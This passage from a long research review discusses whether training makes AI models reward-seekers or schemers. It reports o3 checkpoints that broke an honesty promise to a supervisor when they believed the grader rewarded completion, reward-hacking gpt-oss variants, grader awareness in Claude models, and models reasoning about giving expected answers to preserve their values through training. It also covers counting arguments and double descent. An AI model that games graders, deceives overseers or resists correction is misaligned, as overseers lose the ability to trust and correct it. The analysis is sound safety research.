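A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. Using log odds makes results comparable even when a model already uses one style nearly all the time. The researchers trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and the measure correctly identified each model's preferred authority on short programming tasks.

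### What reinforcement learning did to o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during the run, whether the opposing authority was users or the leadership. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more responsive to preferences in general.

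In another test, a model had promised its supervisor to be honest, but then faced a programming task it could complete only by breaking that promise. The documents described either a grader that rewarded completing the task and leadership that preferred honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
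|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one. The late version's 87 per cent rate of broken promises was close to its rate before it read any documents. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced the rate to well below the original, perhaps because they all discussed honesty. The difference between the two conditions is therefore better evidence of reward-seeking than either rate alone.

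The models in these tests often generalized in an unintended way, and more reinforcement learning strengthened that tendency. Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that others had trained to hack their rewards. These versions shifted their behaviour towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

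The o3 results have several limits. They come from programming environments, where reinforcement learning is especially intensive and the signs of a grader are easy to recognize. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and in some environments the models rarely recalled the invented facts. The two sets of documents may also have differed in some way that favoured the grader. Because the run included no safety training, the figures don't apply to the released o3.

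*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) independently applied the method to Olmo 3 and did not find the same effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The study was a training course project that tested a single family of models, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, so it doesn't refute the original result. It does suggest that reinforcement learning won't produce measurable reward-seeking in every model.

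Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from Anthropic's models that doesn't depend on invented documents. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was evidently helping it to score well.

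### Why more varied training may not remove reward-seeking

Developers could correct the CoinRun agent by adding training levels with the coin away from the end, so that running to the end earned less reward than going to the coin. An equivalent fix for reward-seeking would need cases where pleasing the grader earns less reward than doing what the developers intend. But the grader determines the reward, so when the two conflict, training favours the model that pleases the grader.

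A reward-seeking model can still lose reward by guessing wrongly what the grader wants. Training would then tend to improve its guesses rather than change its goal. Højmark and colleagues raise this concern about attempts to train misbehaviour away, and cite earlier work in which anti-scheming training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

Better graders remove some conflicts. Developers can also change what the training examples imply, as Betley and colleagues did with the requests for insecure code. In "inoculation prompting", the training prompt permits a behaviour the developers would otherwise not want, so that a model rewarded for it isn't learning to defy its instructions. According to Højmark and colleagues, this partly prevents reward hacking from spreading into wider misbehaviour, but the model can still generalize badly.

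A model may seek reward as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The second kind includes scheming. The contrastive method can't tell the two kinds apart, because both kinds of model act on their beliefs about the grader while a grader is present. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers reward-seeking plausible partly because it is a simple goal that involves no unnecessary instrumental reasoning.

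### How traits spread during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes a pattern of reasoning more common if attempts that contain it earn more reward than attempts that don't. Suppose a share q of a model's attempts has some trait. In the simplest equation for this process, which biologists call replicator dynamics,

rate of change of q = q × (1 − q) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

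The same equation has a simpler form if we use the odds, q / (1 − q). The logarithm of the odds grows at a rate equal to the difference in reward, so

final log odds = starting log odds + difference in reward, added up over training.

This resembles Bayes' rule, with the starting odds as the prior and the difference in reward as the evidence. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly separates how strongly training selects for a pattern of reasoning from how likely the pattern was to begin with. If two traits always earn the same reward, as the coin and wall goals do on ordinary CoinRun levels, the simple equation leaves their relative odds unchanged.

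*Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, adds learning to this account. Reasoning about reward may help a model at first, but the model can also get better at each task without it. If the model improves quickly in this way, reward-seeking loses its advantage before it has become common.

Suppose a system seeks reward in 1 of every 1,000 attempts at the start, and those attempts earn 0.2 more on average than the others. If that advantage stayed constant, reward-seeking would reach half of all attempts after about 35 units of time. But if direct skill halves the advantage every 10 units, the log odds of reward-seeking rise by only 2.9 in total, and it levels off at about 1.8 per cent of attempts.

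Suppose the model trains in ten environments at once, and a fifth of any increase in reward-seeking in one environment carries over to each of the others. Reward-seeking then grows 2.8 times as fast. If direct skill in one environment does not help in the others, the log odds of reward-seeking rise by 8.1 and its share ends at about 76 per cent. If direct skill carries over equally well, the advantage also disappears 2.8 times as fast, and in this simple calculation the share stays at 1.8 per cent.

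In the more detailed model in *Physics of RL*, skill at reward-seeking also improves with practice and carries over between environments. In its simulations, more varied training made reward-seeking more likely, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as skill at doing the task directly. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed to become dominant. According to the post, some of the model's assumptions are unrealistic. For example, the model assumes that getting better at doing a task directly does nothing to improve the attempts that involve reasoning about reward.

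Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, formalises this kind of reasoning in a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common, and the researchers verified it on language models in several reinforcement learning set-ups. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

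This prediction is consistent with the CoinRun results, where variety helped the intended goal because it created cases in which the proxy failed. Adding a new environment with its own grader weakens strategies that work in only one environment, but it need not create any case in which reward-seeking fails. The effect of added training therefore depends on whether pursuing the proxy earns less reward than pursuing the intended goal.

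Generality alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over good behaviour either. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also works across many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward, and doing what the developers intend is general too. If graders were always right, reward-seeking and doing what the developers intend could earn equal reward. The result would then depend on how likely the model was to use each strategy at the start and how quickly it improved at each. Every grading mistake that a model can predict adds to the advantage of reward-seeking.

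A reward-seeking model might also behave well where there is no grader. In reply to another comment, the post's author suggested that such a model could predict what a good grader would reward in its situation and do that. Meinke instead expects reward-seeking models to misbehave once they predict that graders are absent or easy to fool. The experiments on o3 can't settle this disagreement because they varied what the model believed the grader would reward, not whether it believed there was a grader.

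## Counting and simplicity arguments about scheming

A schemer's behaviour in training may not reveal that it is scheming, so estimates of how likely scheming is have relied mostly on theory, particularly arguments about how many goals would lead a system to scheme and how simple those goals are.

### Three kinds of model with perfect scores

In a talk transcribed as *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) assumes a future training process so varied that, to score well, a model must understand exactly what its developers want. In CoinRun terms, training already includes levels where the coin has been moved. Hubinger describes three kinds of model that would still score perfectly, and compares them to people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he already wants what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, and studies it to find out what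 that is. A schemer is like Blaise Pascal, who would rather do mathematics but obeys because he fears hell.

Hubinger argues that there is essentially one way to have exactly God's values and several ways to point to the Bible, but a huge number of ways to be a Pascal, because almost any long-term goal will do. To connect this count with simplicity, he divides a model into a world model, a search procedure and an objective. All three kinds of model need the same world model and search procedure, so only their objectives differ in complexity. A model like Christ has to store everything the developers want, while a schemer can have the simplest possible long-term objective. The schemer's advantage therefore grows with the complexity of the developers' objective.

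This argument assumes that training reaches much the same solution whatever route it takes. Hubinger gives a second argument for the case where the route matters. Early in training, a model acquires rough proxies, such as an attraction to gold-coloured objects, and later it learns how training works. Gradient descent could then perfect the proxies through many small corrections, but extending them into long-term goals would raise the score at once, because a model with a long-term goal of getting gold objects has a reason to do whatever training rewards now. After that, the score would no longer depend on the goal, so training would not correct it. Hubinger leaned slightly towards thinking that the route doesn't matter, partly because of grokking and the agreement between SGD and Bayesian sampling, but expected schemers by default in either case.

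### Double descent as evidence against speed

Schemers have one clear disadvantage, which is the extra computation needed to work out that behaving well now serves their goal later. A training process that favoured fast algorithms might therefore avoid them. Hubinger doubts that such a process could compete with other training processes, and cites a double descent curve as evidence. Among translation networks of different sizes, the smallest one that fitted the training data had the worst test loss. Hubinger concludes that models forced to use as little computation as possible generalize badly, because real data follow patterns that are short to describe rather than quick to compute.

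The curve is weak evidence for this. A smaller network does less computation, but it also has fewer weights to store, so the peak is as much evidence against compact models as against fast ones. In linear regression, a suitable weight decay penalty removes the peak without changing the model's size or running cost. The curve gives good reason to avoid models that can only just fit their data, but a mild preference for less computation might do no harm. Hubinger suggested a way to test the explanation. If models became available in order of simplicity instead of size, double descent should disappear.

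### Carlsmith's strict and hazy counts

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent if developers use baseline machine learning methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme. Three other kinds of model could score well in training: those that pursue the specified goal, a close proxy for it, or reward within the current episode.

Each of these needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards collecting gold coins, the model has to value the coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, as long as behaving well in training would actually help it gain power later. So there are "more" schemers that score well, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and gives it little weight,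 because it works only if training is about equally likely to select any one model. Most arrangements of car parts aren't cars, but people can still build cars because they don't choose arrangements at random. Suppose the goals that lead to scheming outnumber the rest by 2^100 to 1. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps cancel this advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

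Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where a man went for dinner. If his area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is some reason to guess Chinese, but a weaker one if he picks a cuisine first and we don't know his tastes. Carlsmith calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal.

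Double descent has only a small part in Carlsmith's case. A footnote mentions the second descent over training time as a possible example of inductive bias still selecting between models after training error reaches zero.

### What a simple goal saves and what scheming costs

Carlsmith also estimates how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1 per cent of them to store 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, so a schemer with a very simple goal could save at most about a millionth of the total.

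The saving is probably far smaller, because a schemer has to understand honesty anyway. It saves only the difference between pointing to one stored concept and pointing to another. If the model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, an ordinary goal would need about 50 more parameters than the simplest one.

A strong preference for simple goals would also have odd consequences. If training always selected the simplest long-term goal, and that goal were making as much hydrogen as possible, then even a model trained to collect gold coins would end up with the goal of making hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this would happen, and notes that most stories about schemers involve goals more closely connected to their training.

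Scheming also requires extra computation whenever the model runs. The model has to decide to play along, keep checking whether it could safely stop, and hide any sabotage it attempts in the meantime. Carlsmith imagines a network that can perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If it needs ten steps to decide to play along, it uses 0.1 per cent of the available computation. By the higher estimate, a simple goal saved 0.0001 per cent of the parameters, a share a thousand times smaller.

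The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since a parameter and a step of computation may contribute differently to the score. A model could also limit the slowdown by reasoning in parallel or remembering its conclusion. Carlsmith thinks the slowdown probably outweighs the saved parameters, but that both could be too small to matter in a real training run. Carlsmith regards the remaining argument, the hazy count, as a reason to be agnostic about what training favors.

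### The same count predicts overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies the strict count to a question with a known answer, whether training produces networks that generalize or networks that overfit. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, and by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce one.

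Their example is an experiment by Caballero and co-workers (2022), who trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions from pairs to sums. The training set contained 992 problems, and 19,999^99,999,008 functions answer all of them correctly, a number with more than 430 million digits. Only about 1 in 10^185,000,000 of these functions would get even half of the other problems right. If training picked a function at random from those that fit the training set, the network would have no realistic chance of learning to add, but it did generalize to new problems.

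Researchers have deliberately trained networks to fit their data and generalize badly, so the reason can't be that networks are unable to represent bad functions. Belrose and Pope add that the count wrongly predicts more overfitting in wider networks. They say wider networks never generalize worse if their settings are suitably scaled. That is too strong as a general rule, because larger language models overfit repeated text, but the addition example doesn't depend on it.

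They reply to the hazy counting argument in the same way. There also seem to be many ways for a network to overfit and still score well in training, which is why many researchers once took that possibility seriously.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how we divide up the outcomes. In one standard paradox they mention, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. The probability that the next cube has sides shorter than half a metre is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are. If we know nothing else about the factory, we have no way to choose between these answers. The principle works for coins and dice, but only because people design them to land evenly.

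Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares arguments of this kind to the creationist claim that working proteins could not have evolved because almost no amino acid sequence works. Evolution changes sequences that already work and keeps the improvements, rather than drawing whole sequences at random. AI developers similarly start from existing models and from data that people produced. This explains how a search can reach a very small target, but not whether training is aimed at the goal the developers intended or only at behaviour that earns reward.

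### Does a model have a goal to count?

Someone might accept this and still count goals. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested applying the principle of indifference only to the variables that explain the others. If a model stored its goal in one place and had a general-purpose mechanism that pursued whatever goal was stored there, its goal would explain its behaviour. We could then apply the principle to goals without counting functions.

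Belrose and Pope reject this picture, which they call goal realism. They think a trained network is more likely to have habits triggered by particular situations, and that its "goal" is just people's summary of the resulting behaviour. An engine able to pursue any goal would have to keep a lot of information that its current task doesn't require. Networks trained as a whole for one task also generally do better than networks assembled from separate, reusable parts.

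Even a system with an explicit internal objective may not pursue it in any broad sense. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a classifier picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the system would find ones that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, but it would not blackmail the managers into cancelling operations.

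The example is a good reason not to treat every internal score as a goal, but it leaves open whether other systems have goals. Carlsmith replied that a person buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there and understand that the ticket will help. A model that plans in this way has a goal in the sense relevant to the argument, and Carlsmith's estimate of 25 per cent applies only to goal-directed models. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, pointed out in the comments that evolution shaped organisms as wholes and still produced highly modular ones.

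Belrose and Pope also object to simplicity arguments. If "simple" means "likely", calling scheming simple only restates the claim that it is likely. If it refers to the actual inductive biases of networks, they think the evidence counts against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes slowly with the input, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices subtle signs that it can succeed. This tendency is weak evidence about capable models, which must often respond sharply to small changes, such as the word "not" in an instruction. Belrose and Pope nonetheless put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

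### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the overfitting argument fails because it counts functions rather than programs or parameter settings, many of which can compute the same function.

Suppose some data points lie on a line. Specifying the line takes 20 bits. Memorizing the points takes 40 bits, plus another 30 to determine the function's values everywhere else. If we count functions, there is one line and 2^30 ways to memorize the points. But if every program has 70 bits, a program for the line has 50 bits left over that can take any values without affecting the result. There are therefore 2^50 programs for the line and only 2^30 that memorize, a ratio of 2^20 (about a million) to one, so we should expect generalization when we count programs.

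By the same reasoning, a goal that takes k bits to specify has a weight of 2^−k. In the following example, the intended goal takes 10 bits and each goal that leads to scheming takes 25.

| Goals | Bits per goal | Number of goals | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 10 | 1 | 2^−10 |
| Scheming goals, if there are few | 25 | 2^10, about a thousand | 2^−15 |
| Scheming goals, if there are many | 25 | 2^20, about a million | 2^−5 |

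If each scheming goal is 32,768 times less likely than the intended goal, a thousand scheming goals together are about 32 times less likely than the intended goal, but a million together are about 32 times more likely. We therefore need to know both how simple the goals are and how many there are.

The case with a million goals has the structure that Hubinger's argument requires. The first 5 bits could mean "pursue the following in the long term", and the other 20 could specify anything. The whole class then has a weight of 2^−5, the same as a single 5-bit goal. In general, schemers get more weight under this measure if it takes fewer bits to specify that a model has some long-term goal than to specify the intended goal.

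Steven Byrnes, also an alignment researcher, made the same point in a later comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, calling counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". A list of every possible goal is much longer than a list that contains only helpfulness. Equivalently, "the goal is", with the rest left to chance, is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness". This answers a reviewer of the post who had asked what counting contributes once simplicity determines each goal's weight. Counting adds up the weights of all the goals that lead to the same behaviour in training.

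Hubinger went further and called the absence of overfitting "the entire reason why deceptive alignment is likely". If networks find simple strategies that account for a lot of data, scheming might be one of them. He also repeated his 2019 inference, with the same weakness, that larger networks must be more biased towards simplicity because they generalize better.

Another commenter noticed that Hubinger's calculation includes only one goal that scores well without scheming. There could be many, such as goals that closely track reward within the episode. If there were 2^10 of these and each took 15 bits, their total weight would be 2^−5, the same as that of the million scheming goals. These non-scheming goals might be unsafe in other ways, but they wouldn't make the model a schemer. Hubinger agreed that more realistic assumptions make the calculation harder, and said he meant the simple version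 to show that a counting argument can be consistent with generalization.

### The missing count for real networks

All the bit lengths above are invented, and no one in the exchange had real ones. Belrose objected that Hubinger's weights come from Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible program and no computer can carry out. Results about it need not apply to gradient descent. Hubinger said he would be happy to count parameter settings of actual networks instead, but added, "I don't think we understand it well enough to do so effectively".

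Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had commented on a draft of the post, asked how Hubinger's arguments could then be about parameters. He thought the symbols made informal intuitions look more rigorous than they were. Hubinger compared the symbols to a proof-checker, which can catch errors in reasoning but can't verify the assumptions.

The critics are right that nobody has done the crucial count. It would require specifying which settings of a network's weights amount to scheming and then estimating how often training reaches them. The measurements of volume in small networks are the closest anyone has come, but they cover only non-scheming solutions for ordinary tasks.

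Wentworth thinks a valid version of the argument would use compression or singular learning theory. General-purpose search would then appear in networks for the same reason general rules do. But he doesn't think anyone understands search or inductive bias well enough to make this precise, and he doubts that general-purpose search saves space in current architectures.

In 2026, critics stressed that the share of goals that are friendly to people depends on how we describe the space of goals, much as the answer in the cube example depends on whether we use length or volume. Defenders replied that this share is tiny under almost any description not designed to make it large. But a small share is informative only if we also know something about how the process selects among the possibilities. Only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse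 would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs.

Hubinger also appealed to the Sleeper Agents experiment, in which he and his colleagues trained language models to behave badly when a certain trigger appeared. Subsequent safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. He considered this the strongest available evidence on whether training would eliminate deception. Turner replied that the researchers had trained the deceptive reasoning directly, and that deceptive reasoning that arose as a means to some other goal might respond differently to training. The experiment is evidence that deception can persist once a large model has learned it, but it didn't test how likely a model is to learn it in the first place.

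### How much weight ignorance justifies

Carlsmith accepted that someone using the hazy counting argument would once have assigned substantial probability to overfitting, but denied that this discredits the argument. Suppose Bob ate out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without other information, it seems reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food. Now suppose we learn that he played golf last week, although the town has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Evidently Bob doesn't choose his activities at random, but we learn little from this about what he likes to eat.

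The absence of overfitting shows that training favours some solutions over others, but not that it favours non-schemers over schemers. To show that, we would need a property that training favours and that both overfitted models and schemers lack. The best-known candidate Carlsmith considers is simplicity, but schemers may have simpler goals than other models. Another is behaving similarly in training and in testing, but a schemer pursues the same goal in both.

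This reply refutes the claim that counting provides no evidence at all. But we should have less confidence in the hazy count because it gave the wrong answer about overfitting, a closely related case that we can check. Carlsmith agreed that direct evidence about inductive biases could quickly override the count, and thought that such evidence would be more useful than further debate about the principle of indifference.

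Another commenter considered both counts weak but thought that 0.1 per cent was far too confident. This commenter found it more plausible that scheming would arise because developers accidentally reward it. That argument doesn't depend on how many goals there are or how simple they are.

### What successful generalization rules out

Since trained networks generalize, we can't infer that training will probably produce a certain kind of model just because most functions that fit the data are of that kind. This refutes the strict counting argument if the argument counts functions, or if it counts goals and treats them all as equally likely. It also refutes the idea that training can't find a kind of solution just because that kind is rare.

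A counting argument survives if it weights solutions by the actual inductive bias of training, because a suitable weighting favours the straight line over memorization and the network that adds over the one that guesses. Such a count could favour either schemers or the intended goal. Hubinger's argument about the route training takes also survives, because it doesn't count final solutions.

Good generalization is not evidence against a particular model being a schemer. A schemer has the same reason to behave well on new cases that resemble its training as it had in training, and would misbehave only where it expected to get away with it.

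Belrose and Pope argue that deep learning must be strongly biased towards the kind of generalization people want, because otherwise it wouldn't be economically useful. A commenter replied that, by the same reasoning, the laws of ballistics would be biased towards hitting what gunners aim at. Guns are useful because people have learned to predict where shots will land, and those predictions may fail in conditions that nobody has tried.

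Byrnes pointed out that the counting argument applies only to systems that are already capable of scheming. The CoinRun agents weren't, which helps explain why a few levels with the coin elsewhere corrected most of them. The same correction would fail against a schemer. Whatever its own goal, a schemer would fetch the coin wherever the developers put it, because it would know they were still training it.

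### Models that reason about their own training

To scheme, a model must be able to reason about how training could change it. In 2023, this was largely an assumption about future systems. In 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported that some models occasionally reason, unprompted, about how their behaviour in training will affect what they or later models are like. This goes beyond the awareness of graders that monitors had found in some of Anthropic's models, because the model considers how training affects its values as well as its score.

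In some of these cases, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. In one, it considered giving the expected answer instead of the one it thought was right, so that training would not make it less honest. A model with a bad goal could use the same reasoning to preserve that goal. But the episodes were rare, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal why it gave a particular answer. The reports also don't describe a model that behaved well in training to gain power later, which is what Carlsmith means by scheming.

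## Whether the classical theory was refuted

Arguments about which goals are simple draw on explanations of why large networks predict well. Researchers developed many of these explanations after 2017, when the classical theory seemed to have failed because networks could fit their training data exactly and still predict well. Since 2020, others have argued that the theory did not fail. Some removed the double descent peak by training models differently or measuring their complexity differently, and others found older theorems that apply to large models. If those theorems justified a general preference for simple explanations, they might also justify expecting trained systems to learn simple goals.

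### Tuning the penalty

Most of the models in which researchers had observed double descent had little or no explicit regularization. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, asked whether the peak survives a well-chosen penalty. They proved that it doesn't in linear regression with independent, equally variable Gaussian inputs. If training minimizes the sum of the squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, the best value is

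λ = number of weights × noise variance / sum of the squared true weights.

With 500 weights, a noise variance of 0.25 and true weights whose squares add up to 1, λ is 125 for any number of training examples. With this penalty, adding examples never increases the expected test error, whatever the true weights are.

The proof uses the singular values that cause the peak. With the best penalty, and leaving aside noise in new labels, the expected error is the average of a sum with one term per direction,

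s² / (σ² + λ),

where s² is the noise variance and σ is the singular value. Another training example can raise a singular value but never lower it, so no term can grow. The penalty also prevents a peak, because no term can exceed s²/λ even when σ is close to zero. In the example that is 0.002 per direction, or 1 in total, which is the error of always predicting zero.

The table gives the errors for large problems with the same noise and signal. The number of examples increases down the table, while the model's size stays fixed.

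| Parameters per example | Error without a penalty | Error with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 1.1 | 2.59 | 0.43 |
| 1 | Infinite | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Nakkiran and colleagues proved a similar result for model size. In a problem where a model of size d receives d random combinations of a larger set of inputs, a larger model is never worse if each model uses the best penalty. Tuned penalties also removed the peak in their experiments with random features and convolutional networks. But they found an artificial dataset, with more noise on some inputs than on others, where extra examples can make a model worse even with the best penalty.

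These results support the classical rule that a learner with a complex model class should trade some fit for simplicity. With the best penalty, error doesn't rise as the model grows, so the results don't restore the U-shaped curve over model size. They also don't explain the original puzzle of why some exact fits predict well, because the penalty prevents an exact fit.

### Stopping early

"Deep Double Descent" treated longer training as an increase in complexity, but "Early Stopping in Deep Networks" (Heckel and Yilmaz, 2020) traces the peak in test error over training time to parts of the network that learn at different speeds. Each part has its own U-shaped error curve, and the test error combines these curves.

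Suppose a fast part does best at epoch 10 and a slow part at epoch 1,000. The test error falls at first, rises as the fast part begins to fit noise, and falls again as the slow part learns the pattern. If the slow part's steps were about 100 times as large, both parts would do best at about epoch 10, and the test error would follow a single U-shaped curve. Heckel and Yilmaz adjusted the step sizes of different layers in two standard convolutional networks. This eliminated the double descent, and early stopping then gave significantly better results.

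A network whose training is stopped early has usually not fitted all its training data, so early stopping doesn't explain why a network that fits its data exactly can still generalize well. It also doesn't explain why a network learns some patterns faster than others, which is a question about inductive bias.

### Counting effective parameters

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) re-examined the non-neural models in which Belkin and colleagues had reported double descent. Its experiments support Rohin Shah's objection about decision trees. The error follows an ordinary U or levels off as a fixed number of trees gain leaves, and it falls as more trees are added with the number of leaves fixed. The peak appears where Belkin and colleagues switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier moves or removes it. Curth and colleagues found the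 same in boosting, which trains small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

In linear regression, the change of method at the threshold is hidden. Curth and colleagues proved that, when features outnumber the n training examples, the minimum-norm fit makes the same predictions as a two-step procedure. The first step combines the features into n new ones without using the labels, and the second fits ordinary least squares to those n. Past the threshold, the number of fitted coefficients therefore stays at n, and extra features only add inputs to the first step. By controlling the two steps separately, the researchers could move the peak away from the threshold or produce several peaks.

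Curth and colleagues then replaced the raw number of parameters with an effective number. All these methods predict by taking a weighted combination of the training labels. A method that always predicts the average label has one effective parameter, while one that reproduces every training label has one per training example. They extended this count to new inputs, where a model that fits the training data exactly can have fewer effective parameters than it does on the training inputs. The double descent curves become U-shaped when plotted against the new count, because the effective number of parameters stops increasing past the threshold.

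They also suggest that statisticians overlooked the second descent partly because classical work often tested a model on new noisy labels for the same inputs. A model that fits the training labels exactly also reproduces their noise, so its expected squared error on such a test is twice the noise variance, however large the model is.

As Sterkenburg and colleagues note, this analysis doesn't address deep networks. It also doesn't explain why the first step should produce useful features. That step favours the combinations of features that vary most, and Curth and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be the best for prediction. They cite the statistician John Tukey's suggestion that such combinations should matter more unless nature is "downright mean". This is an assumption about the data that can't be derived from any way of counting parameters.

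### Wilson's defence of the older theory

Wilson accepts that the second descent is real but denies that it calls for a new theory of generalization. The argument starts from soft inductive bias, a preference between solutions that rules none of them out. Wilson's main example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x:

penalty = Σ γ^j × wⱼ²,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of x to the power j, and γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 costs 2 on x and 1,024 on x¹⁰. When the data lie on a straight line, the line is the cheapest exact fit, although the polynomial could bend in many other ways. When the data are noise, the polynomial uses its high powers to fit them. A polynomial of degree 150 did both in Wilson's tests. In another test, a penalized polynomial of degree 15 matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial of degree 15, whatever the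 amount of data and whichever of three functions had generated them.

To connect this with double descent, Wilson uses effective dimensionality, which measures how many directions in weight space the data determine. If λᵢ is the curvature of the training loss in direction i and α is a constant, then

effective dimensionality = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α).

A model's effective dimensionality is the sum of λ/(λ + α) over the curvatures λ of its loss. For curvatures of 100, 10, 0.1 and 0.1, with α = 1, the sum is about 2.1, so the data firmly determine about two of the four directions. In ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100 and in a linear model, the effective dimensionality rose up to the interpolation threshold and then fell along with the test error. Wilson doesn't treat this as proof, because rescaling a network's weights can change the curvature without changing its predictions.

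The formal part of the case is the countable hypothesis bound. Before seeing the data, someone gives each model h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. The proof divides the permitted chance of failure, δ, between the models in proportion to these weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model then satisfies

true risk ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

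If N models have equal weights, this is the classical bound for a finite class. If a model that takes K bits to describe has the weight 2^(−K), it becomes

true risk ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The total number of models no longer appears. The table shows the added term for 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05.

| Description length of the trained model | Added term |
|---|---|
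| 1,000 bits | 8 percentage points |
| 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) | 24 |
| 144,000 bits | 100 |
| 3,200,000 bits | 471 |

The last row is a network with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each that nobody has compressed. Any model that needs more than about 144,000 bits gets no guarantee. To apply the bound, a researcher trains a network, compresses it and uses the size of the compressed file, with a small correction, as K. Large networks can compress well enough for such methods to work. Wilson cites a related bound from Lotfi and co-workers (2022), which guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that a network with millions of parameters misclassifies at most 16.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 images.

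### Random labels and noisy labels

Zhang and colleagues had asked for a measure that distinguishes between learning from true labels and memorizing random ones, and description length does. A random labelling of 50,000 images in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits to record. A model that reproduces it will almost certainly need at least that many, which makes the added term more than 100 percentage points. A model that fits the true labels can have a much shorter description.

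The bound is less informative when a model fits noisy labels exactly. Suppose each label in a yes-or-no problem has a 10 per cent chance of being flipped. Recording which labels are wrong takes about 0.47 bits per example. A model that fits every label has to encode this record, so K grows in proportion to n and the added term never falls below about 40 percentage points. Copying the nearest neighbour's label also fits the data exactly, yet its error is only 18 per cent if the problem is otherwise easy.

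Tighter bounds exist, but Sterkenburg and colleagues point out a limit that applies to all of them. If even the best possible model is wrong on a share q of new cases, a model that fits the training data exactly has zero training error but a true risk of at least q, so no valid bound on the gap between the two can be smaller than q, however large the dataset. The countable hypothesis bound explains how a network that could memorize noise can still predict well when trained on clean data, which is what Wilson mainly means by benign overfitting. It doesn't explain why memorizing noise in the training data sometimes does so little harm. Explaining that still requires results like those of Bartlett and colleagues.

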